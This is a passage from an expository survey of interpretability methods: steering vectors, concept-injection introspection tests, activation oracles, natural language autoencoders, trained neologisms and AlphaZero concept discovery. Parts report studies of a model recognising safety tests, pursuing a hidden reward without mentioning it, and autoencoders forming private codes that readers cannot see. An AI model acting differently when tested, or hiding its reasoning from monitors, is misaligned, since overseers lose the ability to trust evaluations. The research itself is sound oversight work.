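- The size of the effect was not enough to find the interesting vector. A large shift in the output probabilities sometimes meant only a change of formatting, or one nonsensical token followed by the usual answer.
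- "Best" meant most accurate, and the researcher knew the right answers.
- The researcher called the new behaviour step-by-step reasoning.

That last label is open to question. The model could already multiply two given numbers correctly 97.5% of the time, so *Power Steering* suggests that the vector may only help it handle problems written as "*a* = 5 + 6". Tests on other problems partly support this. Accuracy on problems with three variables rose from 6% to 85%, but accuracy on hard word problems fell from 79% to 68%, possibly because the researcher had tuned the vector's strength for the original format. If the vector switched on reasoning in general, it should have helped with the word problems too.

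The researcher also checked when the direction is present without steering. On arithmetic problems, the activations pointed along it 3.7 times as strongly as along a random direction, compared with 0.6 times on word problems unrelated to mathematics. A second vector that raised accuracy just as much was strongest on the non-mathematical problems, at 5.4 times random, so it may have more to do with answering questions in general. Using accuracy scores alone, the researcher would have given both vectors the same label. Input evidence distinguished them, as it distinguished business from war, but it relied on the researcher's sorting of the inputs into mathematical and non-mathematical.

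Other searches leave out the labels at different stages. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) looks for patterns shared by the changes that different training documents would make to a model's weights, and uses them to steer the model. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* trained 20 small add-ons to change a model's behavior, and five of them yielded a vector that people could interpret. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) turns the most influential directions directly into words. For the input "The bridge out of Marin is the", one model's words included "highway", "exit" and "Golden". A reader has to know that the Golden Gate Bridge leads out of Marin County to see why "Golden" belongs.

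### Letting another model read the output

The remaining option in the table is to have a machine do the reading. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) automated nearly everything. They had a model answer the same prompt 30 times with some randomness, averaged the activations over each answer, and calculated the two directions along which these averages varied most. They then pushed the model both ways along each direction and asked a second language model to name the difference between the two resulting texts.

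To check the names, they asked people what "magic sliders" they would like for controlling the style of an answer to each of 20 prompts. With their best model, 72.8% of the automatic labels matched something people had asked for. Other raters compared the texts with the labels and rated the labels mostly or highly accurate in 75.6% of cases.

The match rate is less impressive than it looks, because a label only had to be reasonably close in meaning to any one of the requests. For example, "snarkiness" could match "sarcasm". With DeepSeek-7B-Chat, whose answers varied mainly in structure and formatting, 35.3% of the labels still matched. When Mallavarapu and Gu ignored the activations and analysed only the texts of the answers, 38.4% matched. The gap of about 35 points between these results and the best model's is therefore probably more informative than the match rate itself.

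The human concept enters this experiment through the instructions to the second model, which must name the "SINGLE most prominent stylistic difference" between the two texts in exactly one word, without mentioning the subject matter. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that some of their directions may track length, variety of vocabulary or the use of bullet points, and that the second model can only use words it has and may choose an approximate one when none fits. A direction that makes answers longer could therefore get the label "formality".

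## Asking a model to describe its own activations

A model that sees only finished texts has to guess what changed inside the model that wrote them. The writing model contains the activations and, unlike an inscription, can answer questions about them. But language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so a model can produce a convincing report of an inner state without drawing on that state. Researchers therefore need a way to make sure the report depends on the activations.

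### Injecting a word

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by changing the activation and checking whether the report changed too.

1. To make a vector for "bread", ask the model to talk about bread, save the activation just before its reply, and subtract the average for many other words.
2. Tell the model that researchers sometimes inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
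3. On some trials, add the vector while the model reads the question and replies. On others, add nothing.
4. Have another model judge whether the reply reports an injection and names the right word.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 did both on about 20% of the trials with an injection. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

The model's "yes" is more informative than the word it names, because adding a "bread" vector makes a model likelier to write about bread, so the right word could result from steering alone. The same vectors did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose right answer was "no", so the model was probably not just agreeing with everything. The detection rate was still 18% when Lindsey invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which suggests that it did not say "yes" just because agreeing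 was the easiest way to mention bread.

Later experiments suggest that noticing an injected concept and naming it are separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. The models often reported an injection but named the wrong concept. Of 4,733 wrong guesses by Qwen, 74.8% were "apple". The wrong guesses were not related to the injected word, as they should have been if the model had partial access to the content. The models also named the concept correctly much less often when the injection stopped at the end of the question. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd, and that the injected vector then pushes the right word into the reply by ordinary steering.

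*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives evidence from inside the model that detecting an injection is separate from naming it. In one of Google's Gemma models, features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that produce a default "no". Naming what was injected depends on largely different mechanisms in later layers. The results also depend heavily on how developers have trained a model to talk about itself. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. When the researchers deleted a direction that makes the trained model refuse requests, it detected far more injections but also raised some false alarms.

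*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that also take images, found that Gemma was the one exception. When asked about its thoughts, it named the injected concept more often than steering alone would explain. Qwen's smaller image model did not, although it detected 61% of the injections.

| Study | Model | Reports an injection | Reports it and names it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
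| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9%, depending on layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0 in 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7%, depending on layer | 0.7–12.9% | 0 in 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma-3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | The same, without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
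| *Did I See It or Think It?* | Gemma-3-27B | At least 34.7% | 34.7% | 3 in 972 |
| *Did I See It or Think It?* | Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 3.3% | None |

Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, so 3 in 972 is much firmer evidence of a low rate. Qwen also said yes to some control questions under injection. At one of its better settings, it claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. It said yes more often to the real question, but not all of those answers reflect introspection.

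For a decipherer, the larger problem is that the injected word is a crib. The researchers built the vector from "bread", so they knew that "bread" was the correct answer. When Lindsey instead injected strong random vectors, which had no known meaning, Opus 4.1 detected 9 in 100. The words it reported included "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that it made them up, but nobody can check without knowing what the vectors mean.

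### Training a reader

The injection experiments rely on an ability that nobody trained the model to have. Researchers can instead teach a model to read activations, using examples where they know the answer. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to work a paradox about quantum mechanics into its next reply. The researchers save an activation from the conversation and pair it with a question ("How does the assistant engage the user?") and an answer ("By presenting paradoxes about quantum mechanics"). A copy of the model receives the activation in place of a word and learns to give the answer. After training on many such examples, the copy can answer new questions, such as what language a text is in. Researchers call models trained this way activation oracles.

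Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several such readers and were wary of the results. Simple rewordings of a question moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. The readers also made things up confidently. One was asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks and produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. A reader may also guess its answer from the question, for example by answering yes when asked whether the model takes the user for a Russian.

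The examples used to train a model to read activations form a small bilingual text that pairs activations with English answers. But researchers can write those answers only for facts they can find out without reading the activations. For other facts, they have to hope that what the model learned generalizes.

### From an activation to English and back

The main proposal of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, published in May 2026, is the natural language autoencoder, which needs no questions or answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns to rebuild activations, but it works from an English description of each one instead of a short list of directions.

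1. The target model, the one under study, reads some text. The researchers save one activation, *h*, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the target, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with *h* standing in for one of the prompt's tokens. It writes a description, *z*, made up of a few short paragraphs.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It reads *z* without seeing *h*, and a last adjustable step turns its final activation into a guess at *h*, written AR(z).
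4. The loss is the squared distance between the guess and the original, averaged over many activations:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

5. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the loss. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes it likelier to write the kind that led to a closer guess.

To express the loss as a score, the researchers compare it with the error of a lazy reconstructor that always guesses the average activation, h̄:

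variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If the lazy error is 10 and the loss is 3, the autoencoder explains 0.7 of the variance. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Two fresh copies of the target don't learn this well, because the verbalizer has never been trained on an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Both copies therefore first train on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which list the four or five features of a text snippet that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the target's activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start alone brings the variance explained to 0.3 or 0.4, and the training described above then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

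A verbalizer could get a respectable reconstruction score with little interpretation, by only quoting what the target model had just read. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, and it explained 64% of the variance in the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

Verbalizers do quote the input text, but they also pick up information that is not in it. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied them to models that hint at a secret word without using it. The models were all given the same text, which contained none of the secret words. The descriptions named the model's own word at 12 to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%, a difference that must have come from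 the activations.

### Invented details

The descriptions also include details that are not in the text and probably not in the activation either. For a couplet about a hungry rabbit, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean history, descriptions named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specifics, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

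An example with invented numbers shows why training doesn't remove them. Let the activation for a passage of Korean history be (3, 4).

| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "A history text" | (3, 2) | 4 |
| "A history text that quotes King Jungjong" | (3, 3) | 1 |

The passage doesn't quote the king, but mentioning him still improves the score because his name points the reconstructor towards Korea. A different false detail might not change the reconstruction at all, in which case it wouldn't lower the score.

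Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how often the details in a description affect the reconstruction. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions produced by a published autoencoder for a Qwen model, changed each one to a false alternative and reconstructed the activation again. Only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference. This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive (in a control, a similar procedure recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time). But even if the true figure were several times higher, the large majority of details would have no effect on the score. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, while masking its content words ruined the reconstruction. The score thus depends on the gist, so the verbalizer can add false details without lowering it much.

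Readers can partly guard against false claims in the descriptions. True claims tend to recur when the verbalizer describes neighbouring tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for repeated themes. On average, deleting a true claim also hurts the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to settle individual cases. Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims during training by having Claude check the claims against the text and reward the accurate ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Doing it only for the last 50 rounds made the checkable claims more accurate without this side effect.

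### Whether this is a bilingual after all

The warm start consists of activations paired with English summaries, much like the parallel text that researchers lack, but the summaries are not translations of the activations. To write each one, Claude read the same snippet as the target and guessed what a language model would make of it, without seeing the activation. The closest parallel is the obelisk from Philae, whose two inscriptions had only some names in common. From enough such pairs, a verbalizer can learn which activations go with texts about rabbits. If the target processes a text in a way that wouldn't occur to Claude, the summary leaves that out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the summaries introduce unknown biases. The summaries' style, short paragraphs with topic headings, even survives the rest of training.

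The later stage uses no English reference text, and its loss cannot determine what any word means. Let π be a reversible recoding of descriptions, for example one that exchanges "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur. Suppose the verbalizer applies the recoding to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes it before reading:

AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z)

The reconstruction and the loss are the same, although every description of a rabbit is now about a mouse. Recoding the descriptions into gibberish would also leave both unchanged. The circuit that compared two pairs had the same ambiguity, because flipping both inputs of its last gate did not change the output.

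In practice, the warm start and a penalty on later drift rule out such recodings. After the warm start, the verbalizer already uses "rabbit" to mean rabbit. Further training subtracts a penalty from the reward based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's next-word probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers' text became garbled while the variance explained kept rising.

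The penalty does not necessarily stop the verbalizer and reconstructor from developing a private code. In an artificial setting where he knew the full content of every activation, Dingeto found that all five ordinary training runs produced false claims that the reconstruction depended on. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The codes disappeared when Dingeto trained the target model itself to keep certain facts easy to read, but this required someone to choose the facts and supply the right answers.

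Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code in the descriptions from the autoencoders trained on Claude. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French only slightly lowered the variance explained.

So the method extends a bilingual more than it replaces one. The copies of the target can already produce English, Claude's summaries show which English goes with which activations, and the penalty preserves that connection while training improves the fit. The unlabelled stage roughly doubles the variance explained and makes the descriptions better at conveying facts that researchers can check. It doesn't help find units, however, because each description covers the whole activation without showing which part prompted which phrase.

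### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description picks out the right activation. A description might list words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model is looking for a gentle way to break bad news. The reconstructor may need only the word list, in which case deleting the claim about what the model is doing wouldn't change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words shift the reconstruction. Yet someone who wants to know why the model wrote what it did cares mostly about this claim. The result of an intervention like the Dallas swap could contradict such a claim, but a reconstruction score can't.

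Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, quantified a related distinction by testing which of two descriptions brought a published reconstructor's output closer to the activation.

| The rival description | How often the verbalizer's own description won |
|---|---|
| One written for an activation from a different conversation | 320 times out of 320 |
| The same description with one claim made false | 60.2% of the time |

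The second result, 60.2%, is close to the 50% that guessing would give. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, it is only one and a half standard errors higher. The experiment covers only one autoencoder. It also assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true, but these descriptions are often wrong in the details, so some of the "false" rivals may have been no worse than the originals. Finally, it tests only claims that a reader could check against the conversation, not claims about what the model was planning or deciding.

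### Editing the description

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld is to turn a description into an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally finishes with a starving rabbit. At the line break, before the second line exists, the descriptions already mention a rabbit, which suggests that the model plans its rhyme. To test this, the researchers rewrote the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference and added it to the activation:

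h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

Here α sets the strength of the push. The edit worked about half the time, making the second line end in "mouse" or "house". Some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on the older Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

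A vector built from a text full of the word "mouse" might just make the model say "mouse". To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after instructions revealing that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the vectors for the original and edited versions. It gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered it in a random direction. The edit contains no number, so it must have acted on something earlier than the choice of a number. The behaviour is fragile, however, and depends on small details of the prompt and on how the software samples the answer.

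Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the descriptions capture what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers lose points. The state could then be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since the same edit would shift all of them in the same direction. That objection applies to steering in general. The edit still tested the description in a way that a reconstruction score could not, because the model might have kept giving even numbers.

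Šekrst and Geld recommend routinely testing any claim about what a state does by editing the claim and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score never supported the claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

### Evidence from outside the descriptions

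Other case studies check the descriptions against evidence that the autoencoder did not help produce. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. They suspected faulty training examples and found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with answers still in the original language. This check is rather like the tripod tablet, because the descriptions suggested where to look, but the training data could easily have contained no such examples.

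In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 instead of 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and was relying on that. Tracing the influence of separately trained features supported this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 had more influence than one for numbers ending in 92.

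The descriptions are harder to check in their most consequential use, which is finding out whether a model behaves well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions indicated such recognition on 26% of the problems in a popular programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can directly observe whether a model recognises a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect recognition. Such descriptions became more common when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and less common when they steered it away. Rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven tests.

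These results show that some state inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. As Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that tracked artificial wording or exam format would respond to the same changes. "This is a test" and "this is written like a test" occur together in nearly all the material, just as an eagle and the need to look up occur together for a vervet. Test questions disguised as real requests, and real requests written like exam questions, would help to separate the two readings, but someone would first have to suggest the second one.

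Anthropic introduced the autoencoder as a method that literally speaks for itself, but its researchers treat the output as a source of hypotheses to confirm by other means. Šekrst and Geld find this approach sensible, but they argue that confirmation is least available where it matters most, because when a model has a hidden aim, there is no faulty training file or known answer to check the output against. Tests on models with planted secrets are one attempt to address this problem.

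### Knowledge the model doesn't report

A verbalizer that only rephrased a model's visible behaviour would never be more useful than asking the model. In November 2026 Bazzani and Mossing tested this with three facts about a text's author: a blogger's age, the period when a prose passage was written, and the first language of someone writing an essay in English. Such facts help a model predict the next word, but developers don't train chatbots to report them. The researchers removed texts that gave the answer away.

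The researchers then asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 wordings, giving it either the text or only descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random places in the text. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. The activations apparently held information about the author that the model used but could not produce when asked.

This is the strongest evidence that a verbalizer can bring out something new, because the right answers came from the authors' records and not from any model. But another Claude model wrote the summaries for the warm start, so the verbalizer may have learned from them to comment on a writer's period or background. Part of the advantage could then come from that training rather than the activation. The advantage also depends on the model being weak at the task. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, which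 leaves less for descriptions to add.

More training of the autoencoder didn't always help, either. Scores on all the tests that Bazzani and Mossing tracked during training improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became worse at showing when a passage was written and which technique the model had used on a mathematics problem, even though the reconstructions kept getting closer to the original activations. A description has limited room, and details that help to rebuild the activation can crowd out the ones a person would want to read.

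## Concepts for which people have no word

Even a description of unlimited length has to use existing words. The Dutch word *gezelligheid* means a kind of warmth and cosiness, often in company, and English has no word for it. A text in Dutch and English would pair it with an approximation, perhaps "cosiness", and a reader who trusted the pairing would slightly misunderstand the word. If a network has a concept that no human language has a word for, even a perfect bilingual could not name it.

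### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think this situation is common. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People and networks divide up the world differently, so a network's concept often overlaps with a human one without matching it.
2. Anyone who gives it the human word will expect it to behave like the human concept and overlook the differences.
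3. A description in ordinary words may be possible, but it is too long to repeat every time and hard to combine with other words.
4. So researchers need new words for the concepts of networks.

They illustrate step 2 with the neuron that tracked whether Amazon reviewers were pleased. They would label it "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet found.

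They assume step 1 instead of defending it at length, and the evidence is mixed. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The paper describes this as a drift towards alien representations. The fall could also mean that the researchers looked for a slightly wrong version of a familiar concept, as happened with the black and white discs in Othello.

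A concept can also differ from ours and still be easy to describe. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) matched units of a sparse autoencoder to first letters. Each letter's unit also covered 25–90% of the tokens with that letter second but not first, compared with 3–27% of tokens with it in neither position. "Has a *b* near the start" therefore describes the unit for *b* quite well, and more accurately than "starts with *b*".

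If a long enough description is always possible, as step 3 concedes, the paragraphs that natural language autoencoders write could in principle be enough for us to understand a network, and new words would only be a convenience. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that short words let us build longer ones, as "house" gives us "houseboat" and "courthouse". That is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't show that we need new ones to understand a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) allows that some concepts may have no natural human description, and notes that researchers have hardly explored those that don't fit human categories.

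### Adding a word to a model

A language model's first layer receives a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, add a word to a model by training one new embedding:

1. They add a token to the vocabulary and start it off with the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate".
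2. They add a request containing the token to ordinary questions, for example "How do I get promoted? Give me an X answer."
3. They pair each question with two answers, one that shows the concept and one that the model would normally give.
4. They adjust the embedding of X until the model favours the answer that shows the concept. Everything else in the model stays fixed.

The training compares how probable an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is now with how probable it was before training:

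gain(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)

loss = −log σ(β[gain(chosen) − gain(normal)]) − log σ(β × gain(chosen))

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed constant. The first term falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the normal one, and the second falls as the chosen answer's absolute probability rises. The model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the new word.

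Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. They scored each word much as researchers score a patch, by how much of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training answers it closed. The words closed 92% of the gap on average. They then asked the model, which had never seen a definition, what each word meant. They tested each definition by putting it into the prompt in place of the word and checking whether the behaviour followed, a method they call plug-in evaluation. Long definitions, which a Gemini model compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, closed 83% of the gap on average. The synonym Gemma gave most often closed only 25%.

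The test can expose a bad definition. One word, whose embedding started out as that of "single", made the model use "like" as often as possible. Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", so the model seems to have defined the starting point instead of the word's final meaning. None of these synonyms closed more than 2% of the gap.

But a definition can also pass without being right. For the word that produced wrong answers, the compiled definition told the model, among other things, to reply with a random word or string of characters. This closed 127% of the gap, meaning the replies scored as even more wrong than the training answers. A random string is incorrect, but it isn't what most people mean by a wrong answer. The score measured how wrong the replies were and didn't check whether they were wrong in the same way as the training answers.

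### "Give me a lack answer"

In an informal trial, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "no", "absence", "void" and "lack". The researchers tried asking for "a lack answer". Gemma's recipe for tiramisu now consisted of little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Over many questions, the average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed

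(42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 27.1 / 41.7 = 65%

of the gap. It also worked on a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has the new word's effect on models but seems unrelated to people. Gemma offered other synonyms in later trials:

| Word in the request | Average sentences | Share of gap closed |
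|---|---|---|
| No request | 42.9 | 0% |
| "record" | 42.8 | 0% |
| "text" | 17.7 | 60% |
| "lack" | 15.8 | 65% |
| "statement" | 7.0 | 86% |

"Record" had no effect, so an odd request isn't enough by itself to shorten answers. But "text" worked almost as well as "lack", though few people would call "text" a synonym for brevity. It would help to know how often randomly chosen ordinary words also shorten answers.

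"Lack" may also make sense because an answer cut down to one sentence leaves out nearly everything the model would normally include. The training answers were both one sentence long and missing most of their usual content, so the embedding could have captured either property. Joshi and colleagues describe this kind of gap in the evidence. If the embedding captured the absence of content, "lack" is a fair translation, and the researchers' label, "single-sentence", is less accurate. Training on long single sentences packed with detail would help to separate the two properties.

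"Lack" passed a causal test even though the model had invented an etymology for it. Anyone can use the word to get shorter answers without knowing why it works or what else it changes. A model that treats "lack" as a request for brevity may also use other words in senses its readers don't share. This is a problem for every label a model writes, because readers take the label's words in their ordinary sense.

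However, strange words from a model are not good evidence of strange concepts. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained a word for child-friendly answers in a Mistral model. Asked to describe such answers, the model sometimes produced "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily", and explained the latter as making things easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these words were failed attempts to produce the new token. They also trained a word for short answers, which cut the average length from 303 words to 53. A plain English instruction cut it to 55, so the new word added very little where people could already say what they wanted.

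New words seem more useful where people can measure something but can't easily describe it. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with examples in the prompt instead. The word may partly convey brevity, since 63% of the answers Gemma produced with it were also short, compared with 47% of those it produced with examples.

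Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had earlier tried to capture a concept of the model's own. They had an older Gemma model score its answers to each question, then trained a word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when asked to make them "extremely" that word, and 3.2 when asked for the opposite. Asked for the opposite kind of tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The researchers read the answers and found that high-scoring ones were effusive and low-scoring ones were often refusals. But the scoring started from a human idea of quality, so the word captured Gemma's version of "good" rather than a concept with no human counterpart.

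### Chess ideas without names

Better candidates come from systems that outperform people. In 2016 AlphaGo surprised expert commentators with its 37th move in a game of Go against Lee Sedol. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think nobody yet understands the general idea behind that move. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas in AlphaZero's chess and tried to teach them to people.

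They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the continuation it preferred, *z*⁺, with those along a worse one, *z*⁻, and looked for a direction *v* that was more strongly present in the preferred one at every step *t*:

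v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. No step required a name for the idea. They then filtered the results in two ways:

- **Can another network learn it?** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
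- **Is it new to people?** They tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns in AlphaZero's activations, using either its own games or games by grandmasters. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1% of those left.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both filters. But the second filter compares games, so an idea missing from grandmasters' games could pass it and still be easy to put into words.

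Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
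| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least about 0.3 for changes like these. Even so, an average gain of 0.85 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

The players never saw a label for any concept, and the researchers had trouble writing one. They described one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warned that such labels oversimplify. In a puzzle for another concept, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, so that Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance justifies the apparent waste of time because it weakens Black's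 king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. Without that weakness, White would be lost.

It is less certain that the players learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying the solutions may simply have prompted them to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. The test with the early version of AlphaZero controlled for this by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved it much less. The test with the grandmasters had no such control. It also didn't ask them to sort positions by concept, which would have shown more directly whether they had grasped what the positions had in common. The researchers say that the common element may not be immediately clear. The results are decent evidence that someone can pick up a skill from unlabelled examples, but weaker evidence that the players acquired the concept the direction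 represents.

### Finding a concept before naming it

So an experiment can identify a concept before anyone names it. Schut and colleagues had a direction for each chess idea before anyone tried to describe it, much as Bennett's sign list let people discuss the signs of Linear B before they could read them. But they found their new concepts by comparing activations and training a second network, not by changing AlphaZero's activations and watching how it played. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, did amplify directions inside the network, but only for chess themes that people had already labelled. A trained word is a clearer case of intervention, since adding it to a prompt changes the model's behaviour whether or not anyone can define it.

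The other conclusion is that people and models understand a new word only through the familiar words and tasks around it. The request "Give me an X answer" shows that X is a property of answers, and the paired answers show which property. *Concept Tokens* (2026) replaced the name "Eiffel Tower" with a new token throughout the Wikipedia article and trained the token's embedding on the result. It did the same with the "Austral Tower", which the model knew nothing about beforehand. Anything specific the second token conveys about its tower has to come from the words of the article, much as Lewis thought new terms get their meaning from old ones.

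Both conclusions seem right, because picking out a concept is different from understanding it. The chess study suggests that understanding a concept doesn't always require a label. The grandmasters did need to share the board, the rules and the aim of winning with AlphaZero, and these served as anchors in place of words. With a network trained on the calls of an unknown animal, people could learn to recognise which calls activate a certain state, but they would have no game to play that could test their understanding of it.

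## Checking a reading when there is no key

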